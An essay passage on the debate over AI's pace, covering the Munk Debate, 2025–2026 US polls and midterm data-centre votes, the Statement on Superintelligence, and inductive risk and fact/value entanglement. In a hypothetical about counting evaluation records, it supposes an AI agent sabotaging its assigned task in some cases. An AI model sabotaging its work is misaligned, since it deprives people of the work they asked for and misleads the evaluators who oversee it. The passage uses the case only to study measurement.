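The Munk Debate on AI, held in Toronto in June 2023, shows how easily skilled speakers can answer different questions. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it, and LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The Munk Debates judge the result by the change in votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

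LeCun argued that AI was not an existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. These positions are close, because both make safety depend on people solving the problem. A passenger can call flying safe because engineers inspect the aircraft, but the engineers would have no reason to inspect it if they didn't treat a crash as a real possibility.

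Mitchell doubted that dangerous AI was possible in the foreseeable future and argued that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. The distraction argument is about priorities and could be right even if the motion were true. All four speakers discussed when very capable AI might arrive, though the motion gave no date, and they often moved on to what governments should do. The vote therefore cannot show which of these issues affected anyone's opinion. Many people could also have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving a net shift of only three points.

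### What “too fast” leaves open

Large majorities of Americans say AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, report almost the same figure. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describe other polls, which made respondents choose between caution and speed.

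| Poll | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | AI is advancing “too quickly”, “at about the right pace”, “too slowly”, “not sure” | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing “too fast”, “about right”, “too slow” | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies should create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if that delays breakthroughs; or quickly, even if they make mistakes | 77%, 23% |
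| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks; or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |

The Pew and AP-NORC figures are less alike than they look. In Pew's sample, 16% chose "not sure", and 75% of the rest said "too quickly". The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The two polls are therefore not good evidence of either a stable mood or a fall in concern. The Axios Harris question probably produced a higher figure partly because few people want to defend mistakes.

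None of these answers specifies a policy. A parent may think AI is moving too fast because of chatbots in schools, a lorry driver because of self-driving trucks, a homeowner because of electricity bills, and an engineer because humans might lose control of it. If the 64% in the AP-NORC poll were split evenly among these four worries, only 16% of the public would share each one. A pause in frontier training might satisfy the engineer but would not remove chatbots from schools.

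The 80,000 Hours podcast infers that the public wants to slow down from the finding that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. This is a reasonable reading, but people who want a slowdown can mean several things. The podcast discusses safety checkpoints, where companies stop until they can prove a dangerous model is under control, and a slowly rising ceiling on computing power. With good tests, a company that proved its model safe would lose little time at a checkpoint, whereas the ceiling would apply to everyone.

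CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI development to slow but not stop, and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. They can have both if China also slows down or is already slower. If China speeds up, they have to choose, and answering that AI is moving "too fast" does not show which they would prefer. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. This suggests many would put control first, but respondents did not have to choose between the two.

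Opinion varies somewhat by party and age. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast, as did 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

Researchers were much more divided about pace in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts asked them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally.

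| Preferred rate | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 35% of the researchers preferred progress slower than the “current speed”, which meant the speed of 2023, and 38% preferred faster progress. The public's answers were strikingly different, but the public was asked to judge the present, while the researchers were asked to compare possible futures. The researchers' question also assumed that all projects would change speed equally, which is useful because it sets aside the fear that a rival will carry on. A researcher who answered “slower” might therefore still oppose a slowdown in the United States alone.

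Experts are more hopeful than the public about what AI will do. In Pew surveys from 2024, 56% of AI experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About six in ten members of the public, but fewer than half of the experts, felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. More than half of each group wanted more control.

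Feeling personally unable to control AI is different from believing that nobody can control it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said there was nothing he could do to control AI and that “It's going to evolve”. Congress may be able to control it even if he can't. Polls about personal control alone don't measure whether people think governments are powerless too.

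### The arguments in US policy in 2026

Trump has refused to slow AI mainly because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but they did so for many different reasons.

The White House accord is voluntary, as Pointer notes, so it falls between the president's position and the calls for legislation. An audit may lead a company to delay a model, but the accord mainly concerns how companies manage development that the government wants to continue.

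A proposed moratorium on data centres would affect the pace of AI more directly. In June 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill went to committee and has not become law, according to NDTV (2026). Even if it passed, frontier AI might not slow for some time. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that the capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. Some supporters of a moratorium care more about water or electricity than about frontier models.

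In local votes on 3 November, the side opposing data-centre development won 40 of 41 ballot contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped their construction. The contests took place in only ten states, and 21 were in Ohio, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats also won control of Congress, while political groups that favoured faster AI struggled to turn their spending into victories.

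Many people saw the election results as a verdict on AI. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Investors seem to have feared some effect on the industry, since the Nasdaq fell 5.5% that Thursday and Nvidia fell 9.3%. But the fall in share prices doesn't show why people voted as they did.

Polls on voters' reasons appear to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% called data centres “crucial” to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a “major” factor. Both results can be right if Cygnal asked people to name their main issue and NBC let them rate several. Someone who voted mainly because of the cost of living could still count a data centre as a major factor,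 especially if they blamed it for their electricity bill.

Newsweek's claim that supporters of AI were the most likely to lose is weaker. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) as "AI boosters", but we also need to know the share among Republicans who won. If it was also 87%, being a booster made no difference. Newsweek's own scores show that Republicans in Congress were generally much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so a bad year for Republicans would unseat many boosters whatever voters thought about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

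The local votes are strong evidence that people in those places did not want more data centres, but much weaker evidence that Americans want to slow frontier AI. Voters complained about bills, water and surveillance, and some in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". CBS News did find that people who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. But a voter could reject a data centre in Ohio and be happy for a company to train the same model in Arizona.

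### One policy with several reasons behind it

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement listed fears including lost jobs, lost freedoms, threats to national security and human extinction, and people could sign it without sharing all of them.

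The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, three people may all want to protect an endangered species, one out of respect for nature, another because it is God's creation and a third because it might yield a medicine. In 2021 the AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people worried about AI's near-term effects and people worried about its long-term effects should look for agreements of this kind, so that they could work together without first settling their philosophical differences. They thought the quarrel between the two groups could make them miss the chance to influence policy while it was still taking shape.

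The statement deals well with differences in values, but only while its signatories' different reasons support the same policy. If researchers proved that they could keep a superintelligence under control, a signatory who feared only extinction would probably want to lift the ban. One who feared mass unemployment might want to keep it until workers had other means of support, and one who thought people should never create their own superiors might want to keep it permanently. The statement's second condition, public support, leaves them to settle this disagreement later.

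General wording can also hide existing disagreement. Signatories may mean different systems by “superintelligence”, or different majorities by “broad scientific consensus”. They would discover this when someone drafted a law with definitions, penalties and an end date. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, while the statement allows the ban to end, so a signatory could oppose the bill without having changed their mind.

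## Where facts and values are hard to separate

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep its ban in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely. That judgment depends partly on facts and partly on values, because the scientists would have to decide how much evidence is enough and how small a risk counts as safe. Many premises in the AI debate mix fact and value in this way, but methods for sorting an argument into facts and values assume that each premise is one or the other.

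### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also asks how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they did not insist on being surer.

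The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would completely prevent some harm. It is worth taking if

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of precaution

Foster thinks the harm would be 20 times as bad as the burden of preventing it, so she would act at any probability above 5%. Grant thinks it would be only 4 times as bad, so he would act only above 25%. Both accept a forecast of 10%, so Foster would act and Grant would not. Foster will probably say that the risk is real and Grant that it is speculative, and they will sound as if they disagree about the facts.

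This language is common in the AI debate. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, who called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from "real issues". She may think the probability is practically zero, or only that it is too low to deserve attention now. Asking her to estimate the probability would help to show which she means.

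The threshold also depends on facts. If the precaution prevented only half the harm, Foster's threshold would rise to 10% and Grant's to 50%. Someone may therefore dismiss a risk because they doubt the remedy.

### Value judgments inside the research

Rudner mainly discussed a scientist's decision to accept a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds the same problem at earlier stages, when researchers choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 a panel of seven, working at the paper industry's request, settled its disagreements by majority vote.

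A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as a tumour will rarely miss one but may cause regulators to be too strict, while counting none of them may leave the public exposed to a poison. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally reduce this problem, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

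The results also needed interpreting. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not detect a 1% increase in cancer, so it could not show whether a low dose was harmless. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

AI evaluators face similar choices. Suppose an evaluator reads 200 records of an AI agent at work. In 4 of them the agent clearly sabotages its task, and in another 12 it may be either sabotaging the task or just doing it badly. The sabotage rate is 8% if the evaluator counts the doubtful cases as sabotage and 2% if not. If a law blocks the release of any model with a rate above 5%, the outcome depends on whether the evaluator thinks it is worse to miss sabotage or to mistake poor work for it. A legislator who sees only the final percentage would not know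 that it depended on this judgment.

The burden of proof matters in the same way. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 times for the speed-up at Anthropic includes the company's threshold of 2 for stronger safeguards. Whether Anthropic should act as though it has reached the threshold depends on whether one requires proof that the pace has doubled or proof that it has not.

Douglas thinks values should affect only how much evidence a person requires before accepting a claim. Wanting the claim to be true is no reason to believe it. Values also matter little when an error is very unlikely or would have no practical consequences.

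### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some words describe and judge at once, and more evidence does not separate the two. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gives the example of “cruel”. A historian who calls a king cruel tells readers what he was like and also condemns him. Putnam argues that the word can't be split into a description, such as “causes deep suffering”, and an expression of disapproval. He points out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without usually being cruel, and that people can be very cruel without causing obvious pain. To know which acts the word covers, we have to understand what people find wrong with cruelty.

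The word “safe” also combines fact and value. An engineer can measure how often a model helps someone make a weapon, but calling the model safe means judging the remaining risk acceptable. Values affect what the engineer measures, too. A model that refuses to discuss drug doses may protect a person who is considering an overdose and endanger a patient whose carer needs the information urgently.

“Progress” can mean that AI models score higher on tests or that people's lives get better. Calling a rise in Epoch AI's index “progress” makes a slowdown sound like a loss before anyone has asked whether more capable models improve people's lives. Whether something counts as a “harm” often depends on what people are entitled to. If a translator loses her work to a chatbot and has to accept a lower-paid job, economists can measure her loss, but people who agree on the amount may still disagree about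 whether she has suffered a harm that someone should prevent or compensate.

Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some purposes, but denied that every statement must be one or the other. His argument is a problem for methods that give each premise a single label, such as Koçak and colleagues', because “this model is safe” could reasonably get either label. The speaker can avoid much of the problem by instead listing the model's failures and how often they occur, then judging whether they are acceptable. This works less well for “harm”, because someone has to decide which losses to list.

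### How values influence beliefs

Values can also affect which factual claims people accept. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman studied this tendency, which they call cultural cognition. They measured whether participants preferred hierarchy or equality, and individual or collective responsibility. According to The Journalist's Resource, 78% of egalitarians who favoured collective responsibility thought most experts agreed that the world was warming, while 81% of individualists who favoured hierarchy thought experts were divided or mostly disagreed. The pattern reversed on nuclear waste, though the differences were smaller, according to Pacific Standard.

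In the experimental part, participants read about a fictional scientist with elite credentials and were much more likely to judge him an expert if he took the position that fitted their values. This can be rational, since a good reason to believe a claim can also be a reason to doubt the expertise of someone who denies it. But it suggests why appeals to expert opinion may settle little in the AI debate, where a listener can choose between experts who disagree, such as Bengio and LeCun.

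*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) proposes a more specific cause, that people deny a problem because they dislike the usual remedy. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated either a regulatory policy, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market one, such as green technology. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22% of Republicans in the regulation group believed temperatures would rise by at least that much, compared with 55% in the free-market group. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In another experiment, about violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

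These were small experiments, with between 120 and 188 participants each, and larger studies since then give reasons for caution:

- Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested 4,000 American adults and, contrary to their own hypotheses, found no evidence that motivated reasoning explained climate denial.
- Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Campbell and Kay were among the co-authors. The six messages that affected several attitudes moved them by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party.
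- *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* covers 51,224 people in 60 countries and reports no significant difference in how 11 interventions changed the climate beliefs of liberals and conservatives.
- FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt in 2026 to repeat a related finding, that appeals to conservative values make conservatives more favourable to environmental protection.

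Most of this evidence is indirect, because it comes from general tests of climate messages rather than repeats of the 2014 experiment. It still suggests that a 33-point effect on one party is too large to rely on. The link between people's politics and their beliefs about risk is much better established than the reason for it.

It is also hard to tell solution aversion from inductive risk. A burdensome remedy is a good reason to require more evidence before acting, but not a reason to think the problem less likely. A person who says they don't believe in a danger may be requiring more evidence or judging the danger less likely. Researchers could try to separate the two by describing the same AI danger to all participants, presenting a halt to frontier training as the remedy to one group and better computer security to another, and then asking how probable the danger is and the lowest probability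 at which they would act. If the remedy changed only the second answer, the participants would be reasoning much as Foster and Grant do.

### Why more research can prolong a dispute

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues that research often gives both sides of a dispute more evidence to use, because different sciences study different aspects of a complicated problem. With a genetically modified crop, for example, a molecular biologist may study what a new gene does inside the plant while an ecologist studies how it spreads. Each can produce sound results that suit a different set of values. Politicians can then put off a decision about values by asking for more research. Sarewitz thinks people should argue openly about their values first and then use science to pursue the goals they have chosen.

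Facts and values are hard to separate in the debate on the speed of AI. A person who fears an intelligence explosion can cite the acceleration at Anthropic, while one who expects gradual change can cite the small share of American firms that use AI. Both sets of figures may be right, and measuring either more precisely would not show which should guide policy.

But research does sometimes end a dispute, as it did with the asteroid of early 2025. Everyone wanted it to miss the Earth, and everyone agreed on what further measurements would mean. People also don't always have to settle their values first. In the earlier example of a two-year slowdown, a high enough forecast would have led all four voters to agree.

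### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by denying that scientists need to accept or reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine might be pure enough for animals but not for children, so no single decision to accept it would suit every user. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each user apply their own threshold. Foster and Grant could likewise apply their own thresholds to a forecast of 10%.

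Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 10%, which requires another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey could answer that a person can be 10% confident of something without accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence. Jeffrey seems right about the logic, but Rudner's point matters in practice when the number is unstable. One median estimate in FRI's study fell from 37% to 17% when participants had longer to think about nearly the same question. Grant would act on the first figure but not on the second. Somebody has to decide how much thought is enough before publishing, and that depends partly on how much harm an error would do.

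Jeffrey's division of labour works best where forecasters get frequent feedback. If a weather forecaster repeatedly gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains only half the time, people will soon notice the exaggeration. People can correct forecasts of next year's AI benchmark results in much the same way, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to correct it. A forecaster who thinks complacency is the worse mistake could overstate the probability for years without anyone being able to prove it.

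Douglas adds that users cannot apply their own values to choices they never see. Disclosing those choices would solve part of this problem. The evaluator with 200 records could publish "4 clear cases and 12 doubtful ones" instead of a single rate, and readers could then decide how to treat the doubtful ones. But nobody could do this for every small judgment in a long study. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some of the criticism of Rudner but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, whatever form their advice takes. For example, an adviser who thinks a risk is between 2% and 15% may have to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on an official form.

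In 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed another solution, in which scientists hedge their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt, by giving ranges or by saying only that something is possible. Such claims carry almost no inductive risk. But a long-term AI forecast hedged this way may give little information. The final estimates in FRI's study ran from 0.0001% to 55%, a range that includes both Foster's threshold and Grant's.

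Extreme stakes make the difficulty worse. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the measures that would prevent it, those measures are justified when its probability exceeds 0.01%. FRI's sceptics alone gave estimates on both sides of that figure, and nobody has a reliable way to tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.1%. Jeffrey's and Betz's replies are therefore weakest for the forecasts that matter most to people who fear extinction.

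Hedged claims about the present are more useful. Even Kokotajlo and Narayanan agree that nobody has solved alignment. That shared view could justify low-burden measures without a precise forecast, though not a long halt.

### What an imperfect separation can still do

Roughly separating facts from values can show which evidence would change a decision, even if neither part is entirely free of the other. Foster and Grant would both act if the probability were above 25%, and neither would act if it were below 5%. Their different values lead them to disagree about what to do only when the probability is between those figures. A study that moved the forecast from 10% to 15% would not settle that disagreement, but one that moved it to 3% or 30% would.

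This reply is more robust than the others because it requires only a rough idea of how far new evidence could move a forecast, not a forecast free of values. AI forecasts often lack even that. If no one can narrow the risk further than between 2% and 30%, neither Foster nor Grant knows whether it exceeds their own threshold. Both have a reason to want better evidence, provided it would arrive before they have to decide. To avoid the endless research that Sarewitz describes, they should say before a study begins which results would change their votes.
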